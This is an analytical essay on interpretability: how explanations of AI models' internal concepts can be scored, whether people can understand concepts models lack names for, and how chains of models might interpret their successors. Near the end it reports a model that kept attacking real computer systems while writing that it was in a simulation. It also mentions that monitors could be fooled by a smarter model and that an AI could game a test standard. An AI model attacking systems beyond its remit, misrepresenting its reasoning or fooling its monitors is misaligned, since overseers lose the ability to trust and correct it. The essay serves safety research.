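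The familiar language is a weak hint that the proof may not need many new concepts, because any new ideas could be in the missing arguments. Mathematicians are working to understand the proof. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of them filling a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear about it. Less than three weeks after the release, it is too early to say whether they will find the proof just long or also conceptually new.

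### A readable proof from an unreadable process

Even if mathematicians come to understand all these proofs, they may learn little about the models that found them. A proof shows why a theorem is true, but the model may have found it in a completely different way. Tao's account explains why the Jacobian counterexample works, but Claude Fable may never have used the idea of multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one. It could instead have found the formulas by trying many candidates with a helpful pattern.

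A finished proof can leave out part of how the model found it, even when the model wrote that part down. For one of OpenAI's October papers, about the motion of charged particles, Xie found that the summary of the model's reasoning cites a related earlier study six times, while the paper never mentions it. The summary may not match the model's internal computation either.

The mathematical cases are therefore good evidence that people can learn some ideas that a machine reached first, but they provide little evidence that interpretability could find those ideas inside the machine. To test this, Anthropic's researchers could look inside Fable for the ideas in Tao's account while it works on the problem. They might find a direction in the model's activations that tracks whether two polynomials share a root, change it, and see whether the model tries different formulas.

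### Biological ideas taken from inside a model

Researchers in biology have sometimes started by studying how a model reaches its answers instead. In January 2026, Goodfire and Prima Mente, a company that builds AI models for brain disease, reported a possible new kind of marker for Alzheimer's disease. They studied Pleiades, a Prima Mente model trained on the fragments of DNA that dying cells release into the blood. Pleiades could help distinguish samples from people with and without Alzheimer's, and the researchers wanted to know what information it used.

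Their analysis pointed to fragment lengths. They built a much simpler classifier from patterns in those lengths, and it generalized better to a separate group of patients than classifiers based on previously reported kinds of marker. Testing on a separate group matters because a pattern found in one group may come from how a laboratory handled the samples.

Length is a familiar concept, and cancer researchers were already using the lengths of DNA fragments to look for tumours. Only the connection with Alzheimer's was new. People could learn it immediately because the explanation was a short statement about something they could measure. The simple classifier's success supports fragment length as a marker for Alzheimer's, but it doesn't show that Pleiades mostly uses fragment length. The classifier would also leave out any part of the model's method that has no simple description.

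Researchers examined the internal states of the genome model Evo 2 more directly. The Arc Institute led the project and trained the model on DNA sequences without labels describing their function. Goodfire helped examine it with a sparse autoencoder. One feature was active on viral DNA that had become part of bacterial genomes and on the short pieces of viral DNA that bacteria keep as a record of past infections. The researchers could check this against existing maps of those genomes.

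The match shows that Evo 2 had learned a real biological distinction, but a feature for something biologists hadn't discovered would match nothing on the maps. Biologists could still investigate such a feature by altering the DNA where it is active and observing what changes in the cell.

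## Whether more experiments would suffice or a new account of explanation is needed

AI agents could run millions of experiments on a network's unexplained features, so it is tempting to think that more computing power will eventually explain any concept people lack. The argument against this goes as follows:

1. An automated search for explanations needs a score that a machine can calculate, so that it knows which explanations to keep.
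2. Today's scores reward explanations that predict activations from human words, or descriptions from which another model can rebuild the activations.
3. When no human concept fits, a high score of either kind doesn't show that anyone understands what the model represents.
4. So more experiments won't produce that understanding until someone decides what to score instead.

The third step looks right, since autoencoders can rebuild activations well from false descriptions. The second step is weaker, because researchers have proposed other scores. The argument also doesn't specify whether the explanation is for a person, another AI model or a program that checks proofs, and it is much stronger for some of these readers than for others.

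### A variable that nobody can name

Suppose an AI agent does office work for a company, and researchers find a direction in its activations that they call Q and can measure on any task. When Q is strong, the agent usually stops to ask for permission, and when researchers strengthen Q, the agent asks more often. But nobody can say what the tasks with a strong Q have in common. They include some database changes, some polite emails and some spreadsheets, but not others that look the same.

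The researchers have identified Q but not interpreted it, as Pierucci and colleagues use those terms. They have a procedure that reliably finds Q and changes it with stable effects, but they have not expressed in human concepts the distinction it makes.

Pierucci and colleagues look for candidates for unfamiliar concepts among structures that researchers can find again across many contexts, that affect what the model does when changed, and that available methods describe poorly or inconsistently even though the structures are stable.

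They also propose controls for the second condition. One is to add a random direction of the same size, since any large disturbance might change the agent's behaviour. Another is to find the candidate with one set of data and test it with another, because a search through thousands of directions will turn up some striking effects by luck. Researchers who remove Q must also justify the value they replace it with, since zero may not mean that Q is absent.

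Say that adding a random direction makes the agent ask for permission on 24 per cent of tasks, and adding Q's direction seems to make it ask on 70 per cent. The researchers then add Q's direction on 20 new tasks, and the agent asks on 14 of them. Pierucci and colleagues suggest a Bayes factor, which divides the probability of the results under one account by their probability under the other. If each account predicts a single fixed rate, the factor is

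(0.70¹⁴ × 0.30⁶) / (0.24¹⁴ × 0.76⁶) ≈ 12,000

in favour of an effect that is specific to Q.

The condition about poor descriptions is much less convincing, because a bad explainer would also produce them, as may have happened with the neuron for cats and cars. Pierucci and colleagues accept that a candidate may later prove to have an ordinary interpretation, and their examples are hypothetical.

Researchers could learn a lot more about Q without naming it, including which features it resembles and what else it affects. Pierucci and colleagues would count this as a kind of understanding. That seems fair if the facts let someone predict Q's behavior on a task nobody has tried, rather than only recording past measurements.

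### Five ways to score an explanation of Q

| Standard | What earns a high score | What has to use the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction from a label | The reader predicts where Q is strong | A person or a language model |
| Reconstruction | The description is enough to rebuild the activation | A second network |
| Causal abstraction | Swapping Q between runs has the effects that a simple algorithm predicts | A testing program |
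| Compact proof | A short proof guarantees that the network performs well | A checking program |
| Mechanistic estimate | A calculation predicts average behaviour as well as random tests do | An estimating program |

A label such as "risky tasks" would predict Q badly, but the reader may not need one. A language model that sees forty tasks marked with Q's strength might predict Q well on new tasks without putting the pattern into words. If people who study the same forty tasks do no better than chance, the gap between their score and the model's roughly measures what the model has learned and they haven't. This standard can therefore work without human words, but a high score then shows only that a model has the concept, and someone still has to choose test tasks that are hard enough.

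Reconstruction is less informative, because the two halves of an autoencoder could use "risky" as a private word for Q.

#### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction requires an explanation to predict how a network responds to interventions. The researcher writes down a simple algorithm and tests whether the network responds to changes as the algorithm would. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) offers this approach as a common language for the field, which should help researchers avoid "just-so" stories unrelated to how a model works.

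For the office agent, the algorithm might be "work out Q from the task, then ask for permission if Q is strong". To test it, the researcher runs the agent on one task where Q is weak and another where Q is strong, copies Q's value from the second run into the first, and lets the first run continue. If the algorithm is right, the agent should now ask for permission. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps in which the agent's behavior matches the algorithm's output.

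A researcher can run this test without naming Q. But half of the explanation is missing, because the researcher can describe what the agent does with Q but must rely on the network to work out Q from the task.

There is also a problem with how researchers find the variable. Q may be spread over many neurons, so they train an alignment map, a reversible function that rewrites the activation so that Q has its own coordinates. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be any reversible function, one can match any network to any algorithm. The proof makes five assumptions:

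- One could list the possible inputs, as one can with texts.
- Every layer preserves all the information about the input.
- In every layer, some activation would produce each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network gives the right answers on the task.

If an activation still contains the whole input, a powerful enough map can compute the algorithm's variable from that activation and then select an activation that leads to the required output. The map is then doing the computation that the researchers attribute to the network.

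The experiments of Sutter and colleagues suggest that this is a practical problem. In one task, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and a language model has to name Juana. With a flexible map, models with random weights reached 100 per cent accuracy on the swaps, although they couldn't do the task at all. A linear map came close only when the model was fully trained. The theorem itself shows only that a suitable map exists, and such a map could be extremely overfitted and fail on new inputs.

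Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that allowing only linear maps isn't a safe remedy either. This restriction assumes that networks store variables along directions. They imagine adding to an ordinary English model a neuron that records whether the subject of a sentence is male or female, but that nothing later in the model uses. The model also has a direction that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. Suppose somebody wrongly claims that the model writes "is" after "the man" and "are" after "the woman".

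A linear map can make this claim look right by combining the gender neuron and the verb direction into one coordinate, halfway between them. In a made-up example, the neuron's value is −3 for "the man" and 3 for "the woman", and the value along the verb direction is −1 in both sentences because both subjects are singular. Copying the combined coordinate from the woman's sentence into the man's splits the neuron's difference of 6 equally, adding 3 to the neuron and 3 along the verb direction. The verb value rises from −1 to 2, so the model writes "are" after "the man".

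Sutter and colleagues call the result a parasite feature. Using linear maps slightly more flexible than rotations, they found such features in trained models in tests of grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. They conclude that responding correctly to interventions is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation.

This affects Q as well. The researchers might have combined two directions, one that varies between tasks but has no effect and one that makes the agent ask for permission for unrelated reasons. They could check by changing each direction separately. If removing the first leaves the agent's behaviour the same, the agent probably wasn't using it.

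#### Compact proofs

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs, in which a program takes a network's weights and an explanation of the network, and returns a level of accuracy that the network is guaranteed to reach. The program could find the exact accuracy by running the network on every input, but that can take far too long. A good explanation lets it skip most of that work.

Suppose a network picks the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. It has 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 17 million. If an explanation showed that the network effectively compares the numbers in pairs, a proof might have to check only the 64² = 4,096 pairs. An explanation scores well if it leads to a strong guarantee with little computation.

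In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) tried this on one-layer networks that pick the largest of several numbers. Greater understanding led to shorter proofs, and more faithful explanations gave tighter guarantees. But they couldn't shorten one part of the proof by much, and they learned nothing fundamentally new about the networks.

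The main obstacle was that the network differed from the explanation in small ways that followed no pattern. A proof has to assume the worst case for all of these differences. If ten steps can each be off by 1, the proof must allow for a total error of 10, although ten random errors of that size usually add up to about 3. In a network with many layers, these allowances could grow until the guarantee was useless.

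A compact proof could use Q as a coordinate without anyone having to interpret it, but someone would still have to define exactly what the network is supposed to do. This definition is easy to write for "output the largest number" and hard for "ask for permission when a sensible person would".

#### Mechanistic estimates

Gross and colleagues suggest that researchers might settle for estimates of what typically happens instead of guarantees about the worst case. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is working on such estimates. It wants to calculate a network's average behaviour from the network's structure, at least as accurately as testing random inputs would in the same amount of time.

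ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives an example in which a disaster happens only if three things go wrong at once, each with a one-in-a-million chance. If an analysis of the network shows that the three are independent, their chances multiply to 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the three chances separately takes about 3 million runs, while estimating the chance of disaster directly would take about 10¹⁸.

A variable like Q could make this estimate badly wrong. Suppose Q is strong on one task in a thousand. On those tasks, each of the three failures has an independent chance of one in a thousand, and on other tasks none of them ever happens. Each failure still has an overall chance of one in a million. But the chance of all three is now

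10⁻³ × (10⁻³)³ = 10⁻¹²

which is a million times higher. An accurate explanation would therefore have to take account of Q, even if nobody could interpret it.

ARC's general conjecture is the matching sampling principle. Roughly, it holds that every network has an explanation, not much longer than the network itself, that lets an algorithm satisfy

(estimate − true average)² ≤ variance / n

in about the time it takes to run the network *n* times. The right-hand side is the squared error one would expect from *n* random tests. An explanation could cheat by simply containing the true average, so ARC requires the same explanation to work for many randomly chosen situations.

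When the events are rare, this condition is loose for a realistic *n*. In the example, a million random tests would almost certainly include no disasters, so an estimate that ignored Q would also pass. The principle also covers much larger values of *n*, but nobody could run enough tests to check the estimate there. ARC expects that a method that matched sampling on every network would do much better than sampling on trained networks, which have more structure to exploit.

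No person has to read the explanation, and ARC thinks it may be as large and incomprehensible as the network. The talk *Low probability estimation* suggests that the principle could provide a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability. But ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", which loosely means that the algorithm should deduce its answer from the network's structure. Suppose a rough analysis gives an estimated average output of 0, but the network outputs 1 on all hundred inputs tested. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimate would adjust for only those hundred inputs and stay near 0 until something in the network's structure gave a reason to expect 1 on other inputs too.

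So far, ARC has mostly studied networks with random weights, though it has made some progress on two-layer networks in which only the second layer is trained. In 2026, ARC also described fairly general methods for averages of random products and helped launch a public contest to improve its estimates for random networks. This work is still far from applying to language models.

*Obstacles in ARC's agenda* also objects that an explanation with limited space must prioritize what is worth explaining, and that nobody knows how to do this. A later response is that ARC's plans have become more concrete and no longer seem to require solving this problem.

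### Fidelity to the model and clarity to a reader

Proofs and estimates show that a machine can score explanations without relying on human words, but not everyone would call the results explanations. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) separates two questions that the argument at the start of this section treats as one.

One question is whether an explanation matches the model. An explanation is called explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations at each layer. Matching the outputs isn't enough, because two programs can sort a list correctly in completely different ways, and a description of one wouldn't explain the other. This definition doesn't mention a reader, so a faithful explanation could include Q as an unnamed variable.

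The other question is whether the explanation is good for a particular reader. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that this depends on which concepts the reader starts with and what they want to do. They think of an explanation as a compression, a short account that lets someone reproduce or predict a larger set of observations. But they point out that a compressed computer file is shorter than the original without being easier to understand.

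Machines could already score, though imperfectly, how faithful an explanation of Q is to the model. Finding out whether the explanation makes Q clear to people requires testing it on people. An automated search could use the results of such tests as its score, but they would be slow and expensive to collect.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also ask whether a clear explanation always exists. Their strong principle of explanatory optimism is that people can understand everything important about the behaviour of certain kinds of intelligence, given enough time and good tools. The weak principle is that they can understand most of what is important. Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't argue for either principle, but they believe interpretability can't succeed if the weak one is false.

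They compare the idea to universal computers, each of which can simulate any other. The comparison does little to support the principle, because a person with enough paper can simulate a network without understanding it. ARC's approach could work even if both principles were false, since its explanations are meant for an algorithm.

*The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more general theory, in which a model is interpretable only relative to some reader, who could be an expert or another AI. The version it develops in detail assumes a reader with a fixed vocabulary and limited time, and has three requirements. Each concept must have the same meaning in the model as it does for the reader. The output must depend only on the values of those concepts. And the model must combine the concepts in ways the reader can follow.

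Q breaks the second requirement because changing Q would still change whether the agent asked for permission, even if researchers held every concept in the vocabulary constant. Researchers could therefore use the theory to detect that a concept is missing, but they couldn't add it to a fixed vocabulary.

Barbiero and colleagues define a concept's meaning by the changes that increase it. For example, enlarging an apple increases its size, so a model's "size" concept would differ from ours if the enlargement didn't increase it. Researchers could define Q similarly, by collecting task edits that each strengthen Q. People who could predict which new edits would strengthen Q would have learned something about it, even if nobody had found a phrase for it.

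### Carrying on with experiments

Cammarata recommends studying a network's own neurons and circuits with fast, ordinary science, in which agents run many experiments to test explanations. Cammarata thinks readable neurons make this possible, and warns against optimising any single score for how readable a network is. This casts doubt on the first premise of the argument, that a search for explanations needs a score. Biologists worked out how the heart pumps blood without a numerical score for understanding organs. They made predictions that could fail, and kept the explanations whose predictions came true.

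But those biologists used their own judgement about which predictions mattered. An agent that works alone on a million neurons needs a rule for which explanations to keep, and in practice that rule is a score. A good score could test how well an explanation predicts what happens when researchers change Q in a new situation. Such predictions require no human word for Q, and an explanation that only sounds right should often get them wrong.

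*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) uses a score of this kind. Its system finds unexpected behaviour in language models and explains it by editing the prompt to see what changes the behaviour. The paper then tests how well agents can predict the results of these edits. Agents with tools for reading activations did no better than agents that just read the transcript.

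This result weakens the second premise, because researchers already have a score that rewards neither labels nor reconstruction. It also suggests that the lack of a good score isn't the only problem, since the current tools didn't help with this one. Better tools, found through more experiments, might still help. But the edits are to ordinary prompts, so agents might never think of the edits that would reveal an unfamiliar concept.

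The argument against relying on experiments seems too strong. More experiments could help an AI system predict and control variables like Q, but they are much less likely to help people understand Q unless someone also tests what people learn.

### Letting each model interpret the next

Another hope is that people won't have to interpret the most capable models directly. They could use a model they trust to interpret a slightly more capable one, use that one to interpret its successor, and so on. If the gap between neighbouring models stays small, each explainer would lack only a few of the next model's concepts and could perhaps learn those through experiments.

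The gap between the models and people could still grow. Suppose each generation adds 100 concepts that people lack, and people learn 20 of them before the next generation arrives. After five generations, people would lack 400 concepts, even though no model lacked more than 100 of its successor's. If each model has to pass on everything it learns, the last step, explaining the concepts to people, gets harder with each generation.

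People could ask for less than an explanation, such as a verdict on whether the next model is safe to use. They wouldn't have to learn any new concepts, but mistakes could accumulate. If each verdict is right 95 per cent of the time and the mistakes are independent, the chance that five in a row are right is 0.95⁵, or about 77 per cent. But the mistakes may well be correlated, because models trained in similar ways could share a blind spot. If they do, the later verdicts would add little.

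Researchers could test each explainer by asking it to predict how the next model will respond to interventions. This test doesn't require people to understand the concepts. They could also test the whole chain by planting a hidden behaviour in the newest model and checking whether it appears in the report people finally receive. This would be useful for testing known kinds of flaw, but weaker evidence about flaws people can't describe, since nobody would know how to plant one or what the report should contain.

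The chain also needs a trustworthy first model. If the trends in OpenAI's early labelling scores held for modern methods, even a small gap between generations could cause a loss at every step.

### Working on the theory first

ARC's director argues in *Returning to ARC* that a conceptual advance deserves effort now. The director sees a 20 to 30 per cent chance that existing methods for alignment and control will break down before AI is broadly superhuman. If they do, researchers might have months or years to find an alternative, in the middle of a crisis, so it would help to have done much of the thinking already.

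ARC's plan depends on two assumptions. The first is that everything a computer program does has a good explanation. For example, if simulated billiard balls keep gathering on one side of a table, there is a reason, and mathematicians and physicists have eventually found reasons in nearly all such cases. ARC's director thinks this assumption is very likely true.

The second bet is that explaining what a network does isn't much harder than creating it. Training finds complicated behaviour by gradient descent, so perhaps a similar search could find the explanation. The director thinks this bet is less than 50 per cent likely to be right, and gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time.

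These odds may justify the work, but they are a poor reason to delay experiments until the theory is ready. The director also considers much of the current experimental work valuable. Measurement sometimes comes before theory. People measured temperature with thermometers long before physicists explained it as the motion of molecules. In Pierucci and colleagues' terms, they had identified temperature without interpreting it. Careful measurements of variables like Q might likewise give theorists something to explain.

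The director doubts that watching current methods fail will suggest how to fix them, because a model that takes over a government might just be doing on a larger scale what a cheating model does today. That is a reasonable point about bad behaviour, but it seems less convincing for unfamiliar concepts, because researchers have hardly begun to collect examples of them and don't know what those examples would look like.

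### Finding only the concepts that matter

For many purposes, people may not need to understand everything in a model. In 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind defended an approach called pragmatic interpretability, and Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved in a similar direction. On this view, a company that uses the office agent doesn't need to know what Q means if it can tell whether the agent is about to delete files or deceive someone.

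This depends on finding the right human concepts and reading them correctly, which can be difficult even when the concepts are familiar. Pierucci and colleagues describe a 2026 Anthropic investigation of Claude models that were meant to attack simulated computer systems but, because of a setup mistake, could reach real ones. One model, Claude Mythos 5, repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it wasn't. Making it clearer that the systems were real didn't reliably stop the attacks. Anthropic warned against inferring what the model believed from its written reasoning alone.

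"Believes this is a simulation" is an ordinary human concept, but it may not correspond to any single variable in the model. The model could represent something like "a situation in which carrying on is acceptable" and express it as a belief about simulations. Researchers who looked only for the belief would miss what caused the behaviour.

Pierucci and colleagues also object that safety evaluations test for dangers people have already defined, such as deception or power-seeking, while a model might act on a distinction outside these categories. The objection matters less when people can describe the harm. If they worry that the agent will delete files, for instance, they can monitor the files without knowing what Q means.

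ARC faces a version of the same problem, because its estimates depend on a definition of catastrophe. In its example, a team of AI systems examines a model's outputs and decides which are catastrophic, and ARC acknowledges that a smarter model could fool them. Even a perfect estimate of how often the team would flag an output wouldn't account for catastrophes the team failed to recognize.

Karvonen and colleagues found that reading activations gave agents no advantage over reading the transcript, which is awkward for pragmatic interpretability too. But someone who only wants a method that works could accept this and read the transcript. The more important test is whether activations help when the transcript is misleading, as it may have been for Mythos 5.

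### Could an AI system make the conceptual advance?

AI systems have already invented new devices for mathematical proofs, including the strange code in the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. They might also invent a better account of explanation. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, a 2025 talk at Anthropic, presents safely automating alignment research as the key question for solving alignment.

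*Returning to ARC* expresses concern that AI systems' conceptual work may remain "slop" that looks good in the short term, and that people may struggle to understand ideas in unfamiliar areas quickly enough to trust them. ARC still wants to automate its own technical work as fast as it can, and is hiring someone to lead the effort.

Recognising success would be harder than it was for the mathematical results. A proof checker can confirm that a proof is valid, but a definition of explanation isn't valid or invalid in that sense. People would have to judge it by how it handles particular cases. Fortunately, failures of earlier standards provide some good ones. A new standard should give low scores to:

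- labels that work equally well on a network with random weights
- autoencoders whose descriptions are false but consistent
- alignment maps that do the network's computation themselves
- parasite features
- explanations that simply contain the answer to the test question.

A standard for judging explanations should give high scores to correct explanations of concepts that researchers have planted in a model, including concepts that no existing word describes. It should also favour explanations that predict the model's behaviour in new situations. If an AI system designed the standard, researchers would have to keep some test cases secret from it, since it might otherwise design a standard that passed every test case and failed elsewhere.

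Passing every test wouldn't prove the standard was right. Planted concepts may be simpler than natural ones, and a new standard could have loopholes nobody has thought of. ARC's researchers noticed that an explanation could just contain the answer, and changed their conjecture to prevent it. Someone would have to look for similar loopholes in a standard that an AI system proposed.

Asking people to judge a standard for explanations is more realistic than asking them to read the explanations themselves. ARC's matching sampling principle fits on a page, even though the explanations it calls for could be as long as a network's weights. Mathematicians who checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis likewise had to read only its final theorems. If a new standard were equally short, people could examine it, try to break it, and decide whether it measured something they cared about.
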